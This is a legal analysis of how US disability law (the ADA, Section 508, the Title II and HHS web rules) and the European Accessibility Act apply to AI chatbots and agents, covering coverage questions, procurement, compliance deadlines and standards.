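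An AI agent that a developer supplies to a pharmacy is in some ways like a drinks machine in a hospital. Under *Magee*, the customer's safer course is to sue the pharmacy, because supplying the agent is probably not enough to make the developer liable.

### Standing and mootness

Even where the Act covers the software, a federal court will hear the case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a real injury that the court can remedy. Because a private plaintiff under Title III can win only an order governing the defendant's future conduct, courts also ask whether the plaintiff is likely to use the service again.

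The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, has made this test hard to meet. *Website Accessibility Under the ADA and Local Laws* (Reiter and Mazanec, 2026) reports that the court upheld the dismissal of several cases because the plaintiffs had not described a specific intention to use the defendant's services. New York judges now look closely at what the plaintiff wanted to buy.

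In *Fernandez v. Buffalo Billfold Co.* (2026), a blind man said he wanted goods made of Brazilian leather from a company that had never sold any. The judge concluded that he was merely testing websites for compliance and would not return to look for a product the company didn't stock. In *Fernandez v. Cuddle Clones*, the plaintiff said she had wanted a "pet toy", but the company sells only expensive plush replicas of customers' own pets. Although neither side had asked for a hearing, the judge ordered one on whether she had really meant to buy anything.

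Nakata raises a good objection to the *Billfold* ruling: blind customers can't find out what a shop sells without searching its website. The test is easier to meet in Florida. In *Herrera*, the judge accepted the plaintiff's statement that he intended to visit "in the near future", but the shop had not defended the case, so nobody challenged the claim.

A case can also become moot, which means the court has nothing left to fix. A defendant that has stopped the alleged violation must show that it has removed the effects and that the violation can't reasonably be expected to happen again. In a 2026 New York case about a website selling sunglasses, the company submitted a declaration from its head of e-commerce and a report from an accessibility consultant it had worked with since 2023. The consultant found only one minor fault, which the company had corrected. The plaintiff offered no evidence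 in reply, and the judge dismissed the case. Egan, a colleague of Launey and Vu, notes that the plaintiff could still file an amended complaint or sue in state court.

No court has applied these rules to an AI agent, but some effects are predictable. A subscriber who uses an agent every week should have little trouble showing an intention to return, and the conversation logs would record what went wrong. A developer might make a case moot by fixing the agent within days of being sued, perhaps before a judge considers the complaint. But an agent may respond differently to the same request, so a single successful test would be weak evidence that the fault was gone. For the same reason, a plaintiff would be wise to run repeated tests and not rely only on the original failure.

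### How the rulings would apply to AI agents

No court appears to have decided whether Title III covers an AI chatbot or agent. Neither Nakata's August 2026 review nor the running commentary by Vu and colleagues reports a lawsuit over one, though both might have missed a complaint that settled quickly. The table therefore gives predictions based on the website cases.

| Federal appeals court | Ordering agent run by a shop with physical stores | Assistant from a company with no public premises |
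|---|---|---|
| First and Seventh (including Massachusetts and Illinois) | Covered | Probably covered |
| Second (including New York) | Covered | Undecided; most trial judges favour coverage |
| Third and Sixth (including Pennsylvania and Ohio) | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| Eighth (including Minnesota) | Probably covered | Undecided; *Frost* favours coverage |
| Ninth (including California) | Covered | Not covered |
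| Eleventh (including Florida) | Probably covered | Unsettled, and doubtful |

A shop's own agent is the easiest case. If a supermarket's agent takes orders that its branches fill, it does the same job as the Domino's app, and it should not matter that customers type sentences instead of pressing buttons. In courts that require a nexus, it is less certain that the Act covers an agent that only answers questions. Reiter and Mazanec suggest that information about a physical shop, such as its opening hours, can be enough. An agent that only chats about recipes would be closer to the question that Owens left open.

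A stand-alone assistant has no shop to connect it to, and in the Ninth Circuit, pointing to the developer's headquarters probably wouldn't help a customer. The Act applied to Domino's because its software led to its restaurants. But in an earlier case, *Weyer*, the Ninth Circuit favoured an insurance company that had an office, because the office did not offer the disputed policy to the public. By the same reasoning, an AI company's office would not bring its assistant under the Act unless customers went there for the service. A company that sells phones in its own shops and includes an assistant on them might find it harder to avoid the Act, because a customer could argue that the assistant is part of what the shop sells.

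In the First Circuit, the customer would still need to fit the assistant into one of the twelve categories. "Service establishment" seems the best choice for an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks for a monthly fee. The developer might reply that it sells a tool, like a word processor, and does not run an establishment. That reply would be stronger for software that runs entirely on the customer's computer than for an assistant that the company hosts and provides through an account, which looks more like Netflix. Because the result depends so heavily on where the case is heard, a clause in the terms of service that sends disputes to California could decide it.

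When an agent uses another company's website, there are at least two possible defendants, the agent's provider and the website's owner. Suppose a blind customer asks a consumer agent to order dinner from a restaurant's website, and the agent fails because the buttons have no labels. If her screen reader can't read the buttons either, she has much the same claim against the restaurant as Robles had against Domino's. If the site works well with her screen reader and only the agent fails, her claim against the restaurant is much weaker because it has given her a usable way to order.

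She could sue the agent's developer instead, but she would face the same disagreement among courts over online-only businesses. She probably couldn't rely on the restaurant's premises, because the developer doesn't own, lease or operate them. *Magee* supports this conclusion, since having machines in a hospital that the Act covered was not enough to make Coca-Cola liable.

A restaurant with an inaccessible site might also argue that blind customers can now use an agent to order. No court appears to have ruled on this defence, but the treatment of Domino's telephone line suggests that the restaurant would need to prove that the alternative works. It would also have to explain why blind customers should open an account with another company, and perhaps pay for it, when other customers can order directly. The defence would be even weaker if the restaurant blocked agents from its site, a practice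 at issue in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity.

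## What accessibility rules apply to AI that governments buy or offer?

Unlike private businesses, American governments have official technical standards for accessible software. Federal agencies follow the Section 508 standards. The 2024 rule under Title II of the ADA sets another standard for state and local governments, and a parallel rule covers organisations that receive federal health funding. The deadlines for these last two rules are now a year later than planned. An AI assistant on a federal benefits website therefore has to meet testable criteria that don't apply to the same assistant on an American bank's website.

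### How Section 508 reaches an AI product

Suppose a federal benefits agency wants an AI agent that answers claimants' questions, fills in their applications and drafts the agency's letters. Section 508 applies whenever an agency develops, procures, maintains or uses information technology, so it covers the AI agent whether the agency buys it, builds it or accepts a free trial. Disabled employees and disabled members of the public must get access comparable to everyone else's.

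The Access Board's standards define what that means for each kind of technology. The Board last rewrote them in 2017, well before the current generation of AI assistants. The standards enter contracts through the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing. The purchasing agency identifies the standards that apply to the agent, lists them in its invitation to bidders, and asks each bidder for a conformance report. It should then write the requirements into the contract and test the delivered product before accepting it.

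A claimant who can't use the AI agent may sue the agency, as in *Orozco*, or complain to it. The agency must handle the complaint as it would a discrimination complaint. Because the developer has no duty under Section 508, only the agency can put pressure on the developer, for instance by rejecting the product or demanding repairs. Its power to do so depends largely on what it wrote into the contract.

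### The exceptions

The exception for old technology applies to almost no AI agents, because it covers only products that were in use before January 2018 and that nobody has altered since. The exceptions for national security systems and for technology that a contractor acquires incidentally matter more. Under the contractor exception, a consultancy can use an inaccessible agent to write a report for the government, but the agency must still make the report accessible if it publishes it.

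An agency can also claim undue burden or fundamental alteration, as a business can under the ADA. For a new kind of product, it is most likely to use the "best meets" exception. If no AI agent on the market fully conforms to the standards, the agency may buy the one that best meets them and still suits its needs. It must document the decision and give disabled users another way to get the same information, such as a staffed telephone line.

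The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's purchasing, asks agencies about these exceptions in an annual survey. In GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, eight agencies reported 979 "best meets" exceptions in force. Agencies reported only 45 for undue burden and 34 for fundamental alteration. About half of the agencies don't track exceptions, and about two-thirds don't create or maintain plans for the alternative access they must give disabled users. An agency could easily buy an imperfect product as a temporary measure and keep using it indefinitely without anyone noticing.

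### What the standards require of an agent

The Access Board added its own requirements to those it took from WCAG 2.0, and a few of these additions come close to regulating how an agent behaves.

One set of rules covers interoperability with assistive technology. Software must give a screen reader the name, role and state of each control, report changes, and let the assistive technology operate the control. It also must not disrupt the accessibility features of the computer or phone it runs on. That last rule could restrict what an agent does, since moving the cursor and switching windows might leave a blind employee's screen reader reading the wrong window. Web applications that have no access to the device's accessibility services are exempt from these rules if they meet WCAG, so the rules may not cover an assistant in a browser tab even though they cover a desktop agent.

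The functional performance criteria are broader. They describe how people must be able to use a product, such as without vision, without hearing or with limited manual dexterity. A product that takes spoken commands must offer at least one way to operate it without speech, so an agency could not offer a voice agent that works only by speech. Another criterion requires features that make a product simpler and easier to use for people with limited cognitive, language or learning abilities.

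These criteria apply only where the technical requirements don't address one of the product's functions. Whether they cover a conversation is untested. The technical requirements govern how an agent's answer appears on the screen, but not whether the agent interpreted the question correctly. A claimant whose speech or spelling the agent misinterprets could argue that the technical requirements don't address this function, so the criteria apply. The agency might reply that the standards concern how people operate technology, and that poor comprehension is a quality problem for all users. The claimant's reading seems plausible, particularly for speech input, but an agency could probably satisfy the criterion on speech by offering a keyboard, without improving the voice agent.

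Technical support services, including help desks, call centres and automated self-service, must also accommodate the communication needs of disabled users. If an AI agent helps claimants log in to the benefits website, this rule applies to how it communicates as well as to its buttons. The rule covers only technical support, so when the same agent explains who qualifies for a benefit, claimants would have to rely on other duties.

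### Is an agent that writes documents an authoring tool?

The standards have a separate provision for authoring tools, numbered 504 but unrelated to Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act. They define an authoring tool as software that authors can use, alone or together, to "create or modify content for use by others". Word processors and website builders clearly fit this definition, and an AI agent that drafts a public notice or builds a web page for an agency's staff seems to fit it just as well.

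If it does, the agent must have a mode that can produce content conforming to WCAG 2.0 at levels A and AA, and a mode that prompts the author to create such content. If it offers templates, some of them must be accessible. When it converts a document from one format to another, it must keep accessibility information, such as descriptions of images, where the new format supports it. An agent that turned a Word file with headings into a PDF without them would break this last rule.

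The provision regulates only what the tool can do, not each document it produces, so a supplier could comply by offering an accessible mode that nobody switches on. The agency's own duties partly fill this gap. Its public content must be accessible, as must several kinds of official communication, including benefit notices, forms and training materials. An inaccessible benefit notice breaks the standards whether an employee or an AI agent wrote it. The authoring-tool rules also set requirements for the product itself, so the agency can demand accessible output from the supplier instead of repairing each document afterwards.

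Coding agents are harder to classify. The standards don't require a tool to support accessible content when an author uses it to edit plain text source code directly. That exception makes sense for a simple text editor, whose user types every line. An employee who asks an agent for "a page where people can book appointments" may never see the code, so the agent resembles a website builder. A supplier could still argue that the exception applies because the agent's output is source code, and neither the courts nor the Access Board appears to have settled the question.

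The rule on prompts also depends on an author being present. An agent that writes and publishes overnight has nobody to ask for an image description. A practical solution would be for the agent to write the description and a person to be responsible for checking it, but the standards don't specify this.

### What a conformance report is worth

Whether the authoring-tool rules are applied to an AI assistant may depend largely on how its developer fills in the conformance report. Suppliers can mark a requirement "not applicable", so a developer that doesn't regard its assistant as an authoring tool can give that answer for the authoring-tool rules. The answer stands unless someone at the agency objects.

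Agencies told GSA that suppliers' reports are inconsistent or unreliable, which leaves the agencies to check the products themselves. Reports on AI products can also become outdated, because each describes one version and the developer may replace the underlying model several times during a contract. A new model might stop adding headings to documents even though the interface hasn't changed. An agency would need a contract that requires retesting after major updates.

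Most agencies are not well equipped to do this testing. GSA's assessment draws on self-reports from 60 agencies and 152 of their component organisations, and another 43 agencies did not respond. The average conformance score was 1.96 out of 5. Agencies reported that 37 percent of their most viewed public web pages, 37 percent of their most viewed public documents and 45 percent of their videos fully conformed.

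The software figures, which only 27 agencies supplied, are the most relevant to AI agents. Together, these agencies owned or operated about 47,000 pieces of software and had tested 5 percent of them in the past year. Of the software tested, 47 percent fully met the standards, so the agencies had confirmed within the year that roughly one product in forty did. Only 15 percent of agencies try out software with disabled people before deploying it.

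Agencies also require accessibility in their purchases more often than they check for it. Forty-eight percent almost always include all the applicable accessibility requirements when they invite bids, but only 30 percent almost always verify what the supplier delivers. GSA found no meaningful correlation between agencies' purchasing scores and how accessible their tested technology was, but it found a moderate correlation for their testing and repair scores. This suggests that accessibility clauses achieve little unless someone tests the product, and the same is likely true of any other requirement in a government AI contract.

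Complaints do little to make up for the lack of testing. Fifteen agencies received 136 complaints in a year, 81 of them at a single agency. GSA wants Congress to strengthen enforcement and clarify which agencies the law covers. It also advises agencies to reject deliverables that don't conform and to require suppliers to fix them at the suppliers' expense.

GSA's assessment treats generative AI mainly as a way to make and repair content. It recommends that agencies train staff to use AI tools to create accessible documents and to evaluate and fix existing ones, and that they check AI-generated content with established testing methods before publishing it. It also urges agencies to buy authoring tools that produce accessible content by default, but doesn't discuss whether an AI agent counts as one. The survey has categories for websites, documents, hardware, software and videos but no separate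 one for AI assistants, so it doesn't show how many assistants conform.

### The web rule for state and local governments

The Justice Department's Title II rule of April 2024 requires governments' web content and mobile apps to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. Like Title III, the rule also covers what an organisation provides through contractors. A city that licenses a chatbot to answer questions about permits is therefore responsible for the chatbot's accessibility, even if a supplier wrote all the code and hosts it. The city has to pursue the supplier through the contract, as a federal agency does under Section 508.

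The rule defines web content broadly enough to cover an assistant's answers as well as its text box and buttons. It doesn't cover a voice agent on an ordinary telephone line, which comes under the older general duties, such as effective communication. The rule also exempts PDFs and similar documents from its technical standard, WCAG, if they concern one person's account and are password-protected. So if a city's agent explains a tax bill in a chat window, the explanation must meet WCAG, but the same explanation produced as a PDF in the resident's password-protected account need not. The city must still communicate effectively with a resident who can't read the PDF.

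Governments serving 50,000 people or more originally had to comply by 24 April 2026. Four days before that deadline, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved it to 26 April 2027. Smaller governments and special districts, such as water authorities, now have until 26 April 2028. The Department made the change through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment on it.

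The Department cited warnings from school, university and small-government representatives about costs and a lack of skilled staff. It also expected many lawsuits against governments that missed the deadline, because private plaintiffs can sue under Title II for a court order and legal fees. Finally, it argued that the 2024 rule was unclear because the official text of WCAG links to explanatory pages that can change at any time. That argument is weak because the World Wide Web Consortium presents those pages as guidance, and the criteria in the 2018 text stay the same.

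In 2024 the Department expected better technology to make compliance easier. It later concluded that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale", so staff would have to do more of the work by hand. A congressman had made the same point about mathematical and scientific materials. The Department cited no test of current tools, and it based the extension partly on the hope that they will improve. GSA's advice to use AI for repairs is consistent with the Department's conclusion if people check the results, but the two agencies differ on how much the tools can do.

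The Department also observed that governments were using generative AI to produce large amounts of content that might be inaccessible. It cited a survey in which 60 percent of responding counties used generative AI at least monthly, and a university's warning that image generators don't supply text descriptions with their pictures. The Department treated this as a reason for delay, because the content increased the risk of lawsuits. It could equally be a reason to hurry, because the 2024 rule exempts most documents that a government posts before its compliance date, unless people currently use them to apply for or take part in a service. Extending the deadline by a year therefore exempts another year's worth of documents, including those that AI systems write.

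The Department estimated that the delay would save $2.8 billion over ten years but could not quantify what disabled people would lose. It noted that governments' existing duties under Title II continue in the meantime. A blind resident who can't use a city's AI agent today can still bring a claim, but has no binding technical standard to cite.

The National Federation of the Blind sued on 21 May 2026 to restore the original dates. According to Jenkins and Vu (2026), the Federation argues that the government had no good reason to skip public comment beforehand and did not seriously consider the harm to disabled people. Its examples include members who could not complete unemployment applications or enrol in classes. The postponed dates still appeared to be in effect in early November, when *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement* (Sims, 2026) described them as a tight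 timeline. They may change again, because the Department is considering changes to the rule's substance and has left open the possibility of further delay.

### The parallel rule for health funding

In May 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted nearly the same requirements for organisations that receive its funding. The rule was issued under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and covers many private hospitals and clinics as well as public bodies. It sets a technical standard for private clinics that take HHS funding, which Title III does not. If such a clinic replaces its online booking form with an AI agent on its website, the agent's interface will have to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA.

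HHS's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) also delayed compliance with this rule by a year, to 11 May 2027 for organisations with 15 or more employees and 10 May 2028 for smaller ones. Its evidence was fairly thin. One survey it relied on had 18 responses from counties, which judged the Justice Department's cost estimates to be accurate or too high, though still more than they had budgeted. The National Federation of the Blind is challenging this delay in the same lawsuit, arguing in part that HHS relied too heavily on anecdotes.

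HHS stressed that recipients must still make reasonable modifications. It expects state agencies that enrol people in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to ensure that disabled residents can get the information they need and apply. An agency that handed enrolment to an AI agent would still have that duty, regardless of when it had to comply with WCAG.

LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal court in Texas vacated another part of the same HHS regulation, the requirement that providers deliver services in the most integrated setting appropriate to a disabled person's needs. The web requirements and their 2027 and 2028 dates appear to remain in place.

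| Rule | Who must comply | Main web standard | Compliance date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 508 | Federal agencies | WCAG 2.0 AA | In force since January 2018 |
| ADA Title II web rule | Governments serving 50,000 people or more | WCAG 2.1 AA | 26 April 2027 |
| ADA Title II web rule | Smaller governments and special districts | WCAG 2.1 AA | 26 April 2028 |
| HHS Section 504 rule | Recipients with 15 or more employees | WCAG 2.1 AA | 11 May 2027 |
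| HHS Section 504 rule | Recipients with fewer than 15 employees | WCAG 2.1 AA | 10 May 2028 |

### Buying AI in Massachusetts

Massachusetts has written accessibility guidance specifically for AI. Under this guidance, state purchasers should define the accessibility standards in their invitation to bid, obtain a conformance report for the AI system, and put accessibility terms in the contract. Before deployment, they should test the system or require the supplier to certify the finished product. The guidance applies WCAG 2.1 to what the AI generates as well as to its controls, so a table in an answer needs to be properly coded. A screen reader should announce each answer when it appears and, if the answer is slow to arrive, announce that the system is still working.

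For AI agents, the state goes further than the federal standards. It wants agents to give explanations and reminders that help people finish a task, and users to have another way to get help, such as a telephone number. Suppliers should also disclose how the system collects data, and how and why it reaches decisions. Several of these requirements govern how an agent behaves, and a state can impose them on suppliers by contract without waiting for AI legislation.

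Some of these requirements would be much easier to enforce than others. An official can check in a minute whether an agent offers a telephone number. Massachusetts also wants agents to interpret users' facial expressions correctly, including those of people with facial differences or people who can't express emotion. It sets no error rate or test for this, so if a supplier promised it in a contract, the state would have difficulty proving a breach.

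## Does the European Accessibility Act cover AI assistants and agents?

The European Accessibility Act doesn't mention AI assistants or agents, but it covers many of them when they are part of a product or service it regulates, such as a phone's operating system or a bank's app. It is less clear whether the Act covers standalone assistants. That depends mostly on whether buying things for someone counts as an e-commerce service, which no court or regulator appears to have decided.

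### What the Act lists

The Act, formally *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), applies only to the products and services listed in Article 2. The products are consumer computers (including phones and tablets) and their operating systems, payment and self-service terminals, e-readers, and consumer devices for communicating or watching audiovisual media. The services are electronic communications, access to audiovisual media, parts of passenger transport, consumer banking, e-books and e-commerce.

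The Act defines a product as a "substance, preparation, or good" made through a manufacturing process. An app hardly fits that description, and operating systems are the only software that Article 2 lists as a separate product. The Act therefore covers an assistant that people download separately only if it is a listed service or part of one. The European Commission must report by 28 June 2030 on whether to add new products and services to the list.

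The European Commission's *Including persons with disabilities in the development of new technologies and AI* (2025), a reply to an EU advisory committee, briefly states that products and services under the Act must meet its requirements "including when using AI systems". A railway therefore can't avoid the Act's requirements by replacing its booking form with an agent. The reply doesn't clarify whether the Act covers an assistant that belongs to no listed service, and neither the Commission nor any national regulator appears to have published detailed guidance on the question.

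### Transport, communications and help desks

For air, rail, long-distance bus and water transport, the Act covers websites, apps, electronic tickets and real-time travel information. This includes an airline's assistant that rebooks passengers after a cancellation. For urban, suburban and regional transport, the transport provisions cover only self-service terminals, so they do not cover an assistant that only reads out a city's bus timetable. If the assistant also sells tickets, the Act's e-commerce rules apply.

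Electronic communications services include messaging apps and internet calls. WhatsApp is therefore a listed service, but Muse may not be, even when someone messages it through WhatsApp. This matters for voice agents because providers of voice communication must also offer real-time text, which the other person sees as it is typed. *Proposal to add new definitions to EN301549 run counter to Standards Mandate*, an objection filed with the standards body ETSI, opposed a draft that would have counted software as a participant in a conversation, pointing out that the EU's communications code limits these services to exchanges between "natural persons". The objection has no legal force, but the wording it quotes supports its position, so a voice agent probably doesn't have to offer real-time text merely because it holds conversations.

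The Act's provision on help desks and call centres is narrow. It applies only to support for a listed product or service, and it requires the support service to give information about accessibility and compatibility with assistive technology "in accessible modes of communication". If a laptop maker replaces its help desk with a voice agent, a deaf customer must have an accessible way to ask whether the laptop works with her hearing aids. The provision doesn't require the agent to give competent repair advice.

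### A bank's chatbot

The Act clearly covers a chatbot that shows consumers their account balance and makes transfers. Its definition of consumer banking includes payment services, consumer credit and services linked to a payment account. Through a cross-reference to other EU law, the definition also includes investment advice, so the Act would cover an AI adviser that recommends funds to consumers even if no bank were involved. It would not cover an agent that serves only business customers.

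The bank remains responsible even if it rents the chatbot from a supplier, because the Act's preamble says that subcontracting should not compromise a service's accessibility. Finland's regulator, Traficom, took the same view of an online shop that relied on a third-party accessibility overlay, according to meeting notes on the W3C's *Nordic Accessibility Community Group* page.

Banking information must also be understandable and no more complex than level B2 (upper intermediate) on the Council of Europe's scale. A bank can check a web page against B2 before publishing it, but a chatbot writes a new explanation of overdraft fees for every customer who asks. The bank would have to instruct the model to write simply and then test samples of its answers. There is a better case for applying the rule to these answers than for limiting it to standard information about the service, as a bank might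 argue. One aim of the banking rules is to let disabled people make well-informed decisions, and a customer may base a decision on the chatbot's answer.

### An assistant built into a phone

The Act's definition of an operating system includes the default interface users see when no application is running. If people can start a phone's assistant from any screen and use it to open apps, change settings and make calls, the assistant is part of how they operate the phone and should fall within the definition.

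It is arguable whether the Act covers a separate assistant app that the manufacturer only preinstalls. The manufacturer could point out that the app has its own name, account and updates, and that the phone works without it. Even a built-in assistant may have functions that look less like those of an operating system, such as writing a poem on a remote server.

The Act applies only to products first supplied in the EU after 28 June 2025, so it would not cover a phone bought in 2024, even if a 2026 update added an assistant. But the Act also treats a free-standing operating system as a product, so a regulator could argue that the new version of the operating system needs to comply.

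The Act is less likely to cover a smart speaker than a phone. Its preamble excludes specialised computers embedded in consumer electronics, so the speaker would probably have to count as communications equipment. That depends on whether people mainly use it for calls and messages.

### A stand-alone assistant that makes purchases

Suppose a consumer asks an agent on her phone to find a kettle for under €40 and buy it. The agent's provider doesn't run a shop or make phones, so the best argument that the Act covers the agent is that it meets the definition of e-commerce services.

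Most of that definition is easy to satisfy. The service must be "provided at a distance", meaning the parties aren't present together. It must operate "through websites and mobile device-based services", which fits an agent in a browser or phone app but perhaps not one on an ordinary telephone line. It must also work "by electronic means" and "at the individual request of a consumer". The kettle buyer has made such a request, and so, probably, has someone who tells an agent to reorder coffee whenever the price drops, although the agent chooses the moment. An office manager buying coffee for the company isn't a consumer.

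The difficult part of the definition is the phrase "with a view to concluding a consumer contract". The agent's whole task is to conclude such a contract, and the definition doesn't require the service provider to be the seller. *Accessibility of e-commerce services and electronic communications services*, from the Dutch consumer regulator ACM, addresses businesses with a website or app where "you or others" offer products or services, which suggests that ACM includes marketplaces. An assistant that displays kettles from several shops and takes payment in the chat looks much like a marketplace and is probably covered.

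The Act less clearly covers an agent that goes to a shop's own website and fills in the order form. According to the preamble, the e-commerce obligations apply to "the online sale of any product or service", but this agent acts for the buyer. Its provider could compare it to a web browser, which people also use to shop, though the comparison is weak if the agent chooses the product and pays for it, since a browser does neither. The law firm Freshfields advises analysing each service's purpose and function case by case. An agent that also manages email and calendars has several purposes, so a court might apply the Act only to the steps that lead to a purchase.

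An AI agent's provider must make the sale of subscriptions accessible, whatever the agent does, because the Act covers online sales to consumers. If an assistant only answers questions and drafts text, its provider probably has no other duties under the Act.

The table sets out how the Act's wording seems to apply, although none of these readings has been tested in court.

| AI system | Does the Act cover it? | Deciding point |
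|---|---|---|
| Bank's chatbot for consumers | Clearly | Part of a consumer banking service |
| Online shop's own assistant | Clearly | Part of an e-commerce website or app |
| Assistant for operating a new phone | Clearly | Part of the operating system |
| Separate assistant app installed before sale | Arguable | Whether it belongs to the operating system |
| Stand-alone assistant with its own checkout | Probably | Resembles a marketplace |
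| Stand-alone agent that buys on other companies' sites | Arguable | Whether acting for the buyer is e-commerce |
| Assistant that only answers and drafts | No, apart from subscription sales | Not a listed service |
| Agent supplied only for use at work | Probably not | Users aren't consumers |

An AI system that is not among the products and services listed in the European Accessibility Act may still have to meet its accessibility requirements under another law. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires this of high-risk systems.

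In Europe, too, a shop with an inaccessible website would struggle to argue that blind customers can use an AI agent instead. *KI-Technologien und Barrierefreiheit*, a guide from Germany's federal accessibility monitoring body (BFIT-Bund), advises that an unlabelled button is still a fault even if an AI tool can explain it, though the guide doesn't interpret the Act.

### What an agent would have to do

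The Act's accessibility requirements, set out in Annex I, hold websites and apps to the same four principles as WCAG. An e-commerce service must also make its identification, security and payment functions accessible. This requirement covers a shopping agent's approval prompt, but Annex I does not require the agent to show one.

Some requirements affect the content of an agent's answers. An e-commerce service must pass on accessibility information about the goods it sells if the company responsible for them has supplied it. The Act's non-binding examples include ensuring that this information "is not deleted". If a manufacturer states that a washing machine has tactile controls, and a shop's agent shortens the listing to price, capacity and colour, a blind customer loses the detail she most needs. The shop has arguably broken the rule, even though her screen reader can read every word of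 the summary.

The product requirements would oblige a phone's assistant to offer alternatives to spoken commands and to biometric identification, such as recognising the owner's voice. It must also protect users' privacy when they use accessibility features, which could matter if the assistant describes a blind user's screen by sending an image of it to a remote server. Finally, it must allow "enough, and flexible amounts of, time for interaction". A voice assistant that always treats a one-second pause as the end of a request is hard to reconcile with this rule, which applies more directly to people who stutter than anything in the ADA.

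Products must also "ensure the consistency of the functionality", which the examples explain as software reacting predictably to a particular action. A regulator could reasonably object if the same command sometimes opened the magnifier and sometimes started a web search, but is unlikely to demand that a language model use identical wording every time.

A broader phrase in Annex I requires services to include "functions, practices, policies and procedures" that address disabled people's needs. Read on its own, it would cover about as much of an agent's conduct as the ADA does. But the phrase introduces a list of specific duties for each type of service, and a court could decide that it creates no duties beyond those.

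For functions that the main requirements don't address, the Act has fallback criteria much like those in Section 508, including one on use without speech.

### The duties of each company

The manufacturer has the heaviest duties for a product. It must design the product to comply, document how it complies, sign an EU declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. No outside inspector has to approve the product first. A company that sells a phone under its own name counts as the manufacturer even if another firm designed it, so a phone maker would be responsible for a built-in assistant that it licensed from an AI developer.

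Importers must check that the manufacturer has carried out the assessment and must not sell a product they have reason to believe is non-compliant. Distributors have a lighter duty to check the CE mark and accompanying documents. An importer or distributor is legally treated as the manufacturer if it puts its own brand on the product or modifies it in a way that may affect compliance.

Service providers, who don't use the CE mark, must explain in their terms and conditions or an equivalent document how the service meets the requirements. They must make this explanation public in both written and oral form. American suppliers' conformance reports serve a similar purpose, but Section 508 doesn't require private companies to give consumers a comparable public statement about their services.

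Providers must also have procedures to keep a service compliant as it changes. This requirement suits AI agents because their underlying models change often. If a bank's agent moves to a new model that presents account information in tables screen readers can't follow, the bank has to notice and correct the problem. The model's developer has no direct duty to the bank's customers under the Act unless it also provides them with a listed product or service.

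A provider that discovers its service doesn't comply must "immediately inform" the national authorities in each member state where it offers the service, with details of the problem and the repair. Manufacturers have a similar duty and must also keep a register of non-compliant products and related complaints. The Act sets no minimum level of seriousness, and the duty applies even if nobody has complained. ACM asks businesses to inform it if they are not compliant.

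The duty is difficult to apply to an agent whose output varies. If one answer in a thousand contains an unreadable table, the provider could treat it as an isolated error or as evidence that the service doesn't comply, and the Act doesn't specify how to choose. A provider that tests its agent regularly will also find more failures to report than one that rarely tests, even if its product is better.

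### Exemptions

The Act exempts microenterprises that provide services, meaning businesses with fewer than ten staff and either an annual turnover or a balance sheet total of no more than €2 million. An eight-person start-up that has raised €10 million from investors keeps the exemption as long as its turnover stays within that limit, however many people use its agent. A bank that deploys the start-up's agent still has to comply. Microenterprises that make products also have to comply, but with less paperwork.

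Larger companies can rely on two exceptions. One applies if compliance would fundamentally alter the "basic nature" of the product or service. A bank could hardly argue that adding a typed option to a voice agent would do this.

The other exception, disproportionate burden, depends on the net cost of compliance relative to the company's overall costs and turnover, weighed against the benefit to disabled people. It excuses a company only from the requirements that are too burdensome, and only as far as necessary. According to the preamble, lack of priority, time or knowledge is not a legitimate reason. A company that has received outside funding for accessibility can't use this exception.

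The company itself assesses whether an exception applies, but it must document the assessment and notify the authorities if it relies on one. Service providers must reassess the burden at least every five years and whenever they alter the service. A developer that releases new features every month might have to reassess often.

National law can complicate the Act's application. According to *EAA*, Wilson's (2026) review of the Act's first year, a French court dismissed a claim against the retailer Auchan by applying a €250 million turnover threshold from an older French law. The claimants have appealed.

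### The transition to 2030

Until 28 June 2030, the Act lets a company go on providing a service with products that it already used lawfully for similar services before the Act applied. This is narrower than Wilson's description of June 2030 as the end of a transitional period for services in use before 2025. Member states may let companies keep old self-service terminals for longer, up to 20 years after the terminals entered use.

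A bank can therefore keep using an old payment terminal for a while, but its chatbot isn't a "product" as the Act defines one, so the bank probably gets no extra time to make a chatbot launched in 2024 comply. Service contracts agreed before 28 June 2025 may also continue unaltered until they expire, for up to five years. A subscriber who joined an AI service in 2024 might have such a contract, unless the company has since changed the terms. Muse and OpenAI's Dots both appeared in 2026, too late to benefit much from either provision.

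### The legal status of EN 301 549

Annex I states general aims, and a harmonised standard gives companies a practical way to meet them. European standards bodies write the standard at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product or service that meets the standard also meets whichever of the Act's requirements the standard covers. The standard is voluntary, so a company may show compliance in another way.

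EN 301 549 is meant to play this role for digital technology. As of early December 2026, its new version, 4.1.1, has been published but apparently not yet cited in the Official Journal. ETSI published it on 2 September, according to Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026), which expected the citation on 16 December. A Luxembourg government notice, *La version 2 du RAWeb et du RAAM débarque début 2027* (Service information et presse, 2026), also puts the citation near the end of the year. The Commission first has to check that the text meets the legal requirements (European Disability Forum, *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out*).

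Some sources overstate the change. Wilson writes that the Act moved from WCAG 2.1 to 2.2 in September, but the Act doesn't refer to WCAG, though the new version of the standard does. The National Disability Authority writes that citation will make the standard "legally binding", although its own explanation of the presumption is more accurate.

According to the catalogue entry for CEN/CENELEC/ETSI's *EN 301549:2021* (2021), the previous version, 3.2.1, is a harmonised standard only under the Web Accessibility Directive, a separate law on public-sector websites and apps. So it seems that no version of EN 301 549 yet gives a presumption of conformity under the EAA. A company that follows version 3.2.1 has useful evidence of compliance, but a regulator doesn't have to accept it.

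Version 4.1.1 is the first written with the EAA in mind, and an annex matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. Once the Commission cites it, the presumption will cover only the requirements matched in that annex. If a bank's chatbot passes every test in the standard but explains a loan in language well above B2, the bank can rely on the presumption only if the standard covers the language rule. The Commission has requested five more standards to support the Act, including one on customer services that could eventually give companies clearer rules for agents that replace a help desk.

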